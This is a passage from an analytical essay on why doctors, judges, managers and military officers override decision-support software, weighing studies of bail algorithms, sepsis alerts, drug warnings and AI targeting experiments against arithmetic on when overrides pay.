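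A commander is more likely to have already formed her own estimate when she is planning an operation or judging an enemy's resolve. By the time software forecasts that her attack will probably fail, she may have spent a week on the plan and briefed her superiors on it. Overconfidence should lead her to discount the advice most at that point. The same officer could therefore trust the software too much when it produces a list of targets and too little when its forecast goes against her plan. No published experiment appears to have tested this on officers.

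An armed force could cheaply test whether it matters if officers see the software's estimate before or after making their own. On a random half of cases, officers would write down their own estimate and how sure they were before seeing the software's. On the other half, they would see the software's first. A few hundred cases with known outcomes would be enough to tell whether the order mattered. Each officer would also have a record of how often she had been right when she said she was 90% sure. Few of the officials in Friedman's survey are likely to have had such a record before they took it.

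## The belief that this case is an exception

An officer can accept that software is more accurate than she is and still think it is wrong in a particular case, because she knows a fact missing from its data. She can think this without being overconfident or disliking machines, and sometimes she will be right.

Meehl's example was a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. It gives Professor X a 0.84 probability of going on Friday night. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and nobody would still accept that estimate. Psychologists use the term "broken-leg case" for a case with a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include.

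Each such fact is rare, but Grove and Meehl point out that there are many of them and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases. They object to how professionals use the example. In the example, both the fact and its consequence are nearly certain, because anyone can see a hip cast and everyone knows that a person wearing one will not be going out. But when a parole board sets a formula aside because a prisoner seems remorseful, it may have misread him, and remorse may have little to do with whether he reoffends.

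### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose that a rule for yes-or-no predictions is right in 80 cases out of 100, and that an expert overrides it in 20 of them. With only two possible answers, her override is right exactly when the rule is wrong. If the rule was wrong in 7 of those 20 cases, or 35%, she corrects 7 errors and introduces 13:

80 + 7 − 13 = 74

Her accuracy is 74%, which is 6 points lower than if she had always followed the rule. In general,

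change in accuracy = share of cases overridden × (2 × share of overrides where the rule was wrong − 1)

so overriding pays only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases she overrides.

The rule is wrong in 20% of all cases but in 35% of those this expert chose to overrule, so she has some ability to spot its mistakes. She still does harm, because she corrects seven errors and causes 13. She may never realise this if she remembers the errors she caught better than the ones she caused. Grove and Meehl quote the economist Jevons on this habit: "men mark where they hit, and not where they miss".

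When a professional and a formula agree, they are equally accurate. If professionals were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would therefore be more accurate than it overall, but the studies show that they aren't.

However, a few overrides could be good even if most are bad. Often a professional disagrees with a formula only because she has weighted the same facts differently or inconsistently. Suppose 4 of the expert's 20 overrides rested on a decisive fact that the rule left out, and the rule was wrong in all 4 of those cases but in only 3 of the other 16. If she had made only those 4 overrides, her accuracy would have been 84%, compared with 80% under a ban on overrides. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that professionals should keep the right to override but set a high threshold for using it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

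The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If wrongly striking a building is nine times as bad as wrongly sparing it, an officer should refuse a recommended strike whenever the chance that the software is wrong exceeds 10%. Her refusals could then be the right decisions even if the software turned out to be correct in most of those cases.

### Managers who hired against the test

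Economists have since measured what happens when professionals override algorithms at work. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire anyone. Half of the workers left within about 99 days, after several weeks of paid training, so the firms wanted people who would stay. Workers hired with the help of the test stayed about 25% longer.

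The researchers then looked at exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. Their data covered 445 managers and 91,000 hires. Exceptions were common. In the average group of applicants, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Workers hired by a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher than another's stayed about 6% less time.

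Some applicants whom managers passed over were hired by the same firm in a later month, which allowed a more direct test. If the managers had seen something special in the yellow applicants they chose first, those workers should have stayed longer than the green ones hired later. Instead, the green ones stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. When managers had chosen a red applicant first, the better-rated applicants they passed over stayed 12% to 14% longer.

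This comparison may make the test look better than it is, because the passed-over applicants who were still available and got a later offer may not be typical. The data also omit job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would appear to have ignored the test. But the main result held when the researchers kept only the groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this error is less likely. Managers also didn't seem to be choosing less loyal workers for their higher productivity. Among the quarter of workers whose hourly output was known, exceptions brought no sizeable gain in output.

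### Judges who overrode the risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges in one city. These judges decide which defendants to release before trial, and the law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. An algorithm scores that risk and recommends release or detention. Across 37,855 cases, the 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

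Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the rota, which assigns judges to defendants practically at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar people. Some lenient judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and the behaviour of the people they released shows roughly how that whole group behaves. Where no judge released everyone, the researchers extrapolated from the trend across judges. They could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants as each judge did. They kept the proportion equal because otherwise a judge who prefers to release more people would look like a poor predictor.

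By this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their discretion raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, but the standard error is 14 percentage points.

The remaining 10%, or about six judges, beat the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain the differences between judges, because their performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well. The better judges had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, but they were less likely to be former police officers.

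The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used facts outside the formula. The judges generally made up their minds from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. Besides the data used for the scores, the report gave details of the charges and sometimes a note from a court officer, for example about signs of mental illness. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

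Angelova and colleagues also built a formula that imitated the judges, much as Goldberg had done with clinicians. The weaker judges did worse than their imitation, as most of Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, as one would expect if they were recognising genuine broken-leg cases. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the evidence suggestive because the sample of judges is small.

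### When an override changes the result

An override is harder to score when it affects what happens next. In Georgia, an algorithm recommends how closely officers should supervise each person on parole. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examined 8,352 cases near the boundaries between supervision levels, where officers overrode about a quarter of the recommendations. When officers supervised parolees more strictly than the algorithm recommended, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% when officers followed the recommendation.

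Assamidanov and Powell conclude that the stricter overrides reduced reoffending, but this doesn't show that the officers were better at predicting it. Closer supervision might have had the same effect on parolees chosen at random. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues studied American federal supervision officers and found that overrides did not improve prediction.

People can sometimes tell when an algorithm has gone wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-protection hotline where a technical fault made the software show some incorrect risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them which scores to distrust. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites research by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step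 in when its recommendations were least accurate.

Direct contact may help experts find real exceptions. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, analysed 5,269 meetings between students and five advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of failing. They tested whether the advisers' choice of help was related to students' later results in ways that the university's data could not explain. About two in three of the advisers' actions passed this test. Unlike the bail judges, who had mostly read a report, the advisers had talked to the students at length, and their notes mention matters such as money troubles and career plans. However, passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, and the advisers were choosing how to help rather than overriding a prediction.

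Experts may also ignore an algorithm more when its output is less informative. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. This is sensible if a mid-range score means that a case could go either way, because modest extra evidence is then enough to favor one outcome, while overturning a prediction that is right 95% of the time takes much stronger evidence.

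### Why people want an exception

Patients can doubt that a formula will fit them because they see themselves as unusual. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis and about 27% when a computer would, although both had the same record of accuracy. In further experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The researchers trace the resistance to a fear that a machine will treat one as an average case, which they call "uniqueness neglect". The resistance faded when they described the machine's care as tailored to the individual.

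Experts can feel the same way about their cases. They may also believe that they have special knowledge, which Sunstein and Gaffe list as a separate cause of algorithm aversion. A commander might correctly say that no two battles are alike, but that is no argument against a formula. Grove and Meehl point out that every explosion is unique and still obeys the laws of chemistry. To justify rejecting the prediction, she would have to name the difference that makes it wrong this time.

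People are more tempted to make exceptions when outcomes are uncertain. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, found that people were less willing to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were harder to predict. They attribute this to a taste for long shots. A good algorithm is often almost exactly right when outcomes are predictable but rarely when they are not, so under uncertainty people see their own hunch as the better gamble.

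Frequent errors also give people more chances to say in hindsight that an experienced officer would have known better. A rule that is right 60% of the time makes 40 mistakes in 100 cases. But an officer who has no extra information and overrides the rule at random will be right in only 40% of the cases she overrides. The rule's poor record is a reason to doubt her forecast as well as the rule's.

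### Exceptions in war

Some commanders' overrides should be better founded than a bail judge's, because a commander can receive information that never enters the system. Suppose software forecasts that a convoy will arrive by dawn, but an engineer at the river reports that the only bridge has just collapsed. The report is almost certainly true, and the convoy will almost certainly be late, so the commander should override the forecast at once. But if she rejects a forecast that the enemy will retreat because the opposing general strikes her as too proud, her judgment is more like that of a parole board that believes it can detect remorse.

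An enemy also creates exceptions on purpose. Suppose that software labels a vehicle a missile launcher, and an officer notices that it has left no tracks in the mud. Eighty per cent of decoys leave no tracks, but neither do 20% of real launchers, because they arrived before the rain. If 10% of the vehicles with this label are decoys, the chance that this one is a decoy is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

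She has found a real clue, but the software is still probably right. If 40% of such vehicles are decoys, the same clue raises the chance that this one is a decoy to 73%, and she should reject the label. Whether her override is sound depends on how often this enemy uses decoys, which an officer looking at a single vehicle is unlikely to know.

The enemy can also fake the clue. Once he learns that officers look for tracks, he can sweep away the tracks behind his real launchers so that the officers dismiss correct warnings. Because deception is always possible in war, an officer can use it to justify rejecting any recommendation she dislikes.

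No armed force appears to have published figures on how often its commanders' overrides were right. To find out, a headquarters would need to record each recommendation, whether the commander accepted it, and what proved true. The commander would write down the reason for each override before the result was known, including the fact she relied on and whether the software had it. Someone who didn't know the commander's decision would then judge whether the software had been right. Refusals on legal grounds or because of orders would go in a separate list, since they aren't disagreements with the prediction.

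The headquarters could then compare overrides based on a new fact with those based on a different reading of the same facts. If the software was wrong in 65% of the new-fact overrides, the headquarters would need about 85 of them to have an 80% chance of showing that the true figure was above half. It might collect that many in a few months, but a single commander might not make that many in her career. Even with about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably rate individual judges.

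If an officer rejected a strike, the record would not show what would have happened had it gone ahead, just as it does not show what a detained defendant would have done if released. A headquarters could learn part of this by observing a random sample of the rejected targets. If duty officers work in rotation and see similar recommendations, it could also compare officers who reject many with officers who reject few, as the researchers did with the judges.

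A record of officers' reasons for overriding the software, and of the outcomes, would also show which reasons keep proving correct. If officers regularly identified decoys by their lack of tracks, engineers could give the software data on tracks, and officers would no longer need to override it for that reason. They would still have to check the results, because the enemy might start sweeping away the tracks of real vehicles.

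## False alarms, workload and timing in hospital decision support

Hospital software logs each warning and what the physician did next, a kind of record that armed forces seem to lack. The logs show that physicians override most of the warnings they receive. A physician may override a warning for reasons other than algorithm aversion: the warning may be wrong, it may come too late, or dealing with it may take time that she needs for a patient.

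### An accurate program that few hospitals adopted

In 1972 the surgeon Timothy de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds published a trial of a computer program that diagnosed the causes of acute abdominal pain. Staff recorded each patient's symptoms on a standard form. The program then calculated the probability of each possible disease, based on how often past patients with that disease had the same symptoms. It was right for about 92% of the 304 patients, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right for about 80%.

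Later, eight centres tried the program on more than 16,000 patients. Doctors used it in about three-quarters of the cases where they could have, and the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 46% to 65%. Yet most hospitals never used the program routinely.

Distrust can't be the whole explanation, since most doctors who had the program used it. But somebody had to fill in the form and enter the data for every patient. Some of the improvement probably came from the form, which made junior doctors ask every question, and a hospital could keep that benefit without the computer.

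Later systems avoided the typing by taking data straight from the patient's electronic record. They could also interrupt a physician without being asked, which created a new problem.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a hospital has 1,000 patients and 2% of them have a dangerous illness. Its software has a sensitivity of 80%, which means that it flags 80% of the ill patients, and a specificity of 90%, which means that it correctly leaves 90% of the others alone. It will flag 16 of the 20 ill patients and 98 of the 980 others, so the share of alarms that are right is

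16 / (16 + 98) = 0.14

Six alarms in seven are false because so few patients are ill, even though both percentages sound good. Catching all 20 ill patients would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 17%, whereas a specificity of 99% would raise it to about 62%.

A physician who pays less attention to such alarms does not necessarily dislike algorithms. She may still be wrong to ignore them, because a flagged patient is seven times as likely to be ill as the average patient. If each check takes five minutes, she will spend 36 minutes for every ill patient she finds, which is well worth it if the illness is often fatal. But if she had already recognised 12 of the 16 ill patients, she will spend nearly two and a half hours checking alarms for each patient she would otherwise have missed.

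### A widely used sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, a maker of patient-record software, sells hospitals a model that estimates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all patients, according to a summary by the NHLBI, an American government health institute. This implies that only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

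Even the correct alerts were often redundant. Cases that the model caught and clinicians had missed made up only 7% of all sepsis cases, or roughly a fifth of those the model caught, according to figures in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The dispute was partly about what counted as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the onset of sepsis differently.

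Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that it did better than the first version in all four health systems they studied. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

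Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got results close to the worked example. In 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of them with sepsis, the second version had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%. Of the stays it flagged, 14.5% involved sepsis, which is six false alarms for every true one. But a score that updates every 15 minutes can raise many alarms during one stay. When the researchers instead evaluated the scores hour by hour, counting an alarm as true only if sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alarms for every true one. This second figure is closer to what a physician on the ward would experience.

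Hospitals often let staff mute an alert for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the model became barely better than chance at distinguishing patients who were about to develop sepsis from those who were not. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early on, and muting it can also silence a later, correct one.

Wong and colleagues found that correct sepsis alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. But at the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients fell ill before the model had the blood test result it needs for a reliable score.

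The two studies of the second version show that physicians had good reason to be sceptical of its alerts, but neither measured how often physicians rejected them. In the study by Tuttle and colleagues, the physicians never saw the alerts.

### How often physicians override, and how often they are right

Logs of drug warnings record overrides directly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) reports that software in two Saudi hospitals issued more than three warnings for every drug that physicians ordered for inpatients. Physicians overrode 95% of all warnings. Such logs may understate resistance, since *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (2022) reports that many physicians who had accepted a warning later ordered the same drug again.

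A high override rate is a problem when the warnings are useful, as they often were for drugs that can harm the kidneys. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (2014) found that physicians and other prescribers overrode 78% of 4,120 such warnings. Reviewers examined the records of 289 overrides and judged only 29% of them appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly dismissed more than half of all the warnings.

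The way the warnings were delivered may explain those overrides, since poor advice can't. The same software issued 197,288 warnings of all kinds over the three years, and only about one in 50 concerned the kidneys. A prescriber in the habit of dismissing warnings could easily have dismissed these without reading them. The 40 prescribers who received more than 20 kidney warnings overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode 70%. That difference would fit with repetition wearing people down, but those 40 may also have had different patients or habits.

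### The imaging trial in Germany

In *Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System for Imaging Requests*, Barkhausen, Dijk and colleagues (2025) tested software that advised physicians as they ordered scans in three German university hospitals. The software compared each request with medical guidelines, rated it as appropriate, possibly appropriate or inappropriate, and suggested alternatives. The researchers randomly assigned 13 departments to receive the advice and 13 to work without it.

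| Share of requests rated inappropriate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Departments with advice | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| Departments without advice | 6.3% | 5.2% |

The share of inappropriate requests fell by about the same amount in both groups. In the researchers' statistical model, the departments with advice did 1.3 percentage points worse than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The 99% confidence interval includes a two-point reduction, or about a quarter of the inappropriate requests, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

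Few physicians changed a request that the software had rated inappropriate, and every department stopped using the system when the trial ended, according to Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support fails to reduce inappropriate imaging requests*. The researchers had expected about 20% of requests to be inappropriate but found about 7%, which left little room for improvement.

The system also required a lot of work for little advice. Kroencke, Dijk and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges and insights from implementing clinical decision support systems for radiologic imaging* that physicians had to pick the reason for each scan from long drop-down lists, yet 48% of valid requests received no rating. Only about 4 in every 100 valid requests were rated inappropriate, and some of those warnings may have been mistaken.

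The lists lacked common reasons such as follow-up after surgery, and initially had no ratings for monitoring cancer. Physicians also didn't need advice on scans that a treatment protocol already required. A fourth hospital let them type reasons freely, but the software could match so few of these to its guidelines that the researchers dropped the hospital from the trial. Installation took 26 months instead of the planned two. Some physicians worried that the system would track their individual choices, which is a concern about reputation and blame.

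Other trials have had better results. Radiology Business' *CDS makes ‘modest, but significant’ impact on imaging order appropriateness* reports a small improvement in a randomised trial in the United States. 2 Minute Medicine's *Appropriateness of imaging orders not improved by clinical decision support systems* reports that physicians in another American study changed or cancelled about twice as many inappropriate orders when the software could suggest an alternative. The German software suggested alternatives too, so that feature alone is not enough.

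### When the physician and the model disagree

Better software would remove many bad reasons for rejecting advice, but a model would still have to contradict some of a physician's decisions to improve on them. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that physicians don't know what to do with advice that conflicts with their own view, even when it would lead them to the right answer.

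Suppose that a model is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a physician in 80%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 cases out of 100. The model will be right in 18 of those and the physician in 8, so when they disagree, the chance that the model is right is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

She will be right in 90 cases if she always follows the model, 80 if she always keeps to her own view, and about 85 if she chooses at random whenever they disagree. She does better than the model only if the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where she overrides it. She rarely knows any of these figures, and she can't tell from the disagreement alone whether she or the model is right.

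When a physician and the software disagree, comparing the harm each mistake would do can sometimes decide what to do, as with a recommended strike. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma describe a 68-year-old patient whose symptoms could point to a serious heart condition or a less urgent stomach complaint. The physician suspects the stomach and recommends outpatient follow-up, while the software gives a high probability of heart trouble. Even if she thinks the software is probably wrong, she can keep the patient in for tests, because missing a heart condition would do more harm than testing unnecessarily. The tests may also show which diagnosis is right.

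Marwaha and colleagues suggest that hospitals could give physicians a set procedure for handling such conflicts, but they have not tested the idea.

### Physicians who did change their minds

Physicians do revise their decisions in experiments that present the advice well. In a trial reported in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain and made decisions about the patient's care. They then read advice from the language model GPT-4 and could change their answers. Many did, and their decisions became more accurate.

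Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 study of skin diagnosis in which clinicians deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. More deference is not always better, since physicians also follow wrong advice.

These results make it unlikely that physicians are generally hostile to algorithms. But the experiments removed most of what makes advice annoying on a ward. The physicians were already thinking about the case when the advice came, and they had no other patients waiting.

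### Telling the causes apart

An override rate of 90% could have any of five causes, and a hospital could test for each by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | Change that should reduce overrides |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate advice | Fewer false alarms |
| Interruption | The same advice at a quieter moment |
| Extra work | The same advice without forms or extra clicks |
| Lateness | The same advice before the physician has decided |
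| Algorithm aversion | The same advice under a colleague's name |

Inaccuracy is the best-supported cause, at least for sepsis alerts. Extra work is a likely cause in the German trial, where users complained about it, but the trial did not compare an easy version of the system with a cumbersome one. Interruption is a plausible explanation for the overrides of kidney warnings. It also seems to harm clinicians. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) cites research in which clinicians who received more alerts reported more exhaustion, even when the alerts had become more accurate. Modi concludes that resistance is a reasonable reaction to badly designed systems. That is fair for many systems, but it would not excuse the kidney overrides that reviewers judged wrong.

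Asked what would make them trust AI advice, health workers cite reliability and a good fit with their work, but also transparency, training and control over the decision. Tun, Rahman and colleagues found these themes in 27 studies, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*. Most of the studies were qualitative, so they show what health workers say about trust more than what they do when an alert appears.

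None of these hospital studies made the last comparison in the table, so they can't show how much algorithm aversion remains once the other causes are removed. It may be considerable, but an override log alone is not evidence of it.

### The same problems in a headquarters

False alarms should be at least as common in air defence as in a hospital. If one aircraft in 10,000 is hostile in peacetime, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 99% will raise about 100 false alarms for every true one. In a battle where 20% of aircraft are hostile, 96% of the same software's alarms will be right. A crew that learned to ignore the alarms in peacetime would then be ignoring good advice.

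Unlike sepsis, an enemy can also cause false alarms deliberately and time an attack to exploit them. Cheap drones could set off warnings in one sector until the crew muted them, and the real attack could then follow.

These pressures fall mainly on watch crews and staff officers. A commander planning an operation usually receives advice in a briefing, after her staff have sorted it, so constant interruption is less likely to make her reject it. The staff also do the extra work, which may include retyping supply data from separate slides and spreadsheets before software can forecast anything. They could abandon the system for the same reason the German departments did, whatever the commander thinks of it.

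When staff sort the software's warnings, the commander may conclude that the software is far more accurate than it is. Suppose it sends her staff the 114 warnings from the hospital example, 16 of them correct, and they pass on 12 correct warnings and 8 false ones. She sees 20 warnings, 60% of them correct, although only 14% of the software's warnings were. Her overestimate does little harm as long as the staff keep checking, but it would cause problems if she later took the warnings directly from the software.

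Checking also takes time. If the software gives two hours' warning of an attack and the staff spend 90 minutes confirming it, the commander has half an hour left to respond. She might then believe the advice but reject it because she no longer has time to move her forces.

The four correct warnings that the staff discarded never reach the commander. Staff officers may be especially likely to discard a warning that contradicts a plan she has already approved, because they find it implausible or don't want to bring it to her. Yet a warning can improve her decision only if it contains something she doesn't already believe. If the headquarters logs only her decisions, the log will show no override, and she may sincerely say she has never rejected the software's advice.

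## Blame, responsibility and professional standing

An expert who rejects a better algorithm makes more mistakes, but she may still be doing what is best for her career. Her employer cares mostly about how many mistakes she makes. She also has to care how much each one hurts her, and other people may judge a mistake more harshly if she made it by following a machine.

Take the physician and the model from the hospital example. In the 26 cases out of 100 where they disagree, the model is wrong 8 times and she is wrong 18 times. If every mistake cost her the same, she should follow the model. But suppose that a mistake costs her three times as much when she gave up her own view to follow the machine. Following the model then costs her 8 × 3 = 24, and keeping to her own view costs her 18, so she is better off making ten more mistakes. The two choices cost her the same when the ratio is

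18 / 8 = 2.25

Above that ratio she protects herself by rejecting the model, even if she knows exactly how good it is. For the same reason, she may follow a model that is less accurate than she is if people blame her more for ignoring it than for obeying it.

### The competence penalty

Physicians who rely on AI seem to lose standing with their colleagues. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals to read a story about a physician treating a patient with diabetes and then rate the physician. Each clinician read one of three versions, which differed in how the physician used AI.

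| Use of AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) | Quality of care (1–5 stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

The gap in skill between the top and bottom rows is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Using AI only to verify a decision removed slightly more than half of the penalty. Yet on average the clinicians rated AI slightly above the midpoint of the scale for making assessments more accurate, and higher still if their own institution had customised it. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Medical Economics (*Physicians who use AI face a ‘competence penalty,’ Johns Hopkins study finds*, 2025) that the stigma of using AI, rather than the technology, may be an obstacle to better care.

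"Stigma" may be too strong a word. A clinician who reads that a colleague relied mainly on AI has no evidence that the colleague could have managed without it, so a lower rating for skill could be reasonable. Part of the penalty may also be for needing help of any kind. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people who ask for advice look less competent, and the experiment had no version in which the physician consulted another doctor.

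The participants were volunteers from one health system, recruited in late summer 2024 through a mailing list of about 4,000 people. The researchers expect attitudes to change as AI becomes more common in medicine.

Patients seem to make similar judgements, and did so long before modern AI. In *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007), students, patients in a waiting room and medical students read about a physician who did or did not use a diagnostic program. Every group gave the physician who used no program the highest rating for diagnostic ability.

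*Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* found that 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 on average when the description did not mention AI and 3.58 when the physician used it to choose treatments. They were also less willing to make an appointment with a physician who used AI. The competence rating fell to 3.71 even when the physician used AI only for administrative work, where a lower rating is harder to justify as a judgment of medical skill. But judging by the published confidence intervals, the largest drop was only about 0.3 standard deviations. If it is fair to compare these ratings with those given by colleagues, using AI harms a physician's reputation more among colleagues than among patients.

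None of these studies measured whether physicians reject good advice to protect their reputations. A physician worried about her reputation could instead use AI without disclosing it, or present it as a second check. But a second check makes her more accurate only if she sometimes changes her decision when the AI disagrees, and in those cases a colleague could fairly say that the AI had decided.

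### What mock jurors blame physicians for

A physician who follows an algorithm may also worry about being sued. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave about 2,000 American adults a story in which an AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the patient came to harm. Participants then judged the physician as jurors might.

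When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less blame than those who rejected it. This is unsurprising, because rejecting it meant going against both the AI and usual medical practice. When the AI recommended something unusual, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce blame. Lawyers had feared that physicians would have to ignore unusual advice, even when it was good, to avoid lawsuits. These results suggest that jurors might be more lenient than the lawyers expected toward physicians who follow such advice.

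Rejecting advice can make a physician look worse. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had detected the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, but in one of them the patient's lawyer could point to a correct warning.

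Jurors see only cases in which a patient was harmed. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 AI warnings gets no credit for them in court when she wrongly dismisses the 51st. Fear of being sued could therefore lead her to accept too many warnings, while the competence penalty discourages her from relying on AI at all. Which pressure is stronger probably depends on whether she worries more about losing referrals or being sued. Mock jurors read a short summary and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear from expert witnesses and deliberate together. The experiments are therefore better evidence of people's first reactions than of verdicts.

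### Israeli soldiers and a replica targeting system

The largest experiments on soldiers and AI advice concern decisions to kill. In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants decided whether to approve strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

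*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from people. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study. He does not give the size of the gap, and a gap of two percentage points would matter much less to an army than one of 20.

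In the second experiment, participants saw three pieces of source data for each strike, according to a reader's comment below the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. According to the abstract, this additional information reduced algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky goes further and writes that it eliminated the gap between the groups.

The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but it doesn't meet the strict definition unless participants had evidence that the system was better than the human officers. The study also measured approval rather than accuracy. A participant who approved every strike, including strikes on the wrong people, would have shown no aversion. According to the same reader, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Approval therefore partly reflects how willing someone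 is to use force, whatever the source of the advice.

Caution about killing can't by itself explain why the source mattered, because a cautious officer should hesitate over a human's recommendation too. But it can make a small difference in trust look much larger. Suppose an officer thinks a human analyst's target is 85% likely to be genuine and the system's 80%. If no civilians are nearby, she might require 70% certainty and approve both. If a family lives next door, she might require 83% and approve only the analyst's. She trusts the system equally in both cases. The wider gap at high collateral damage may therefore show only that officers need to be surer when more lives are at stake.

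She may also be thinking about blame. The web page for the University of Haifa project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* lists concern about "accountability gaps" as one possible reason to prefer human assessments. If an analyst was wrong, she can tell investigators that she relied on a qualified colleague, and they can ask him how he reached his conclusion. They can't question software in the same way, so more of the blame may fall on her. Source data would give her something other than the software's output to justify her decision.

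That explanation fits the results, but so does the simpler one that the source data helped participants judge whether the target was genuine. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to vary who would answer for a mistake. The gap's disappearance also doesn't mean that participants made better decisions, because three supporting facts can make a weak recommendation look strong, especially if the system selected them.

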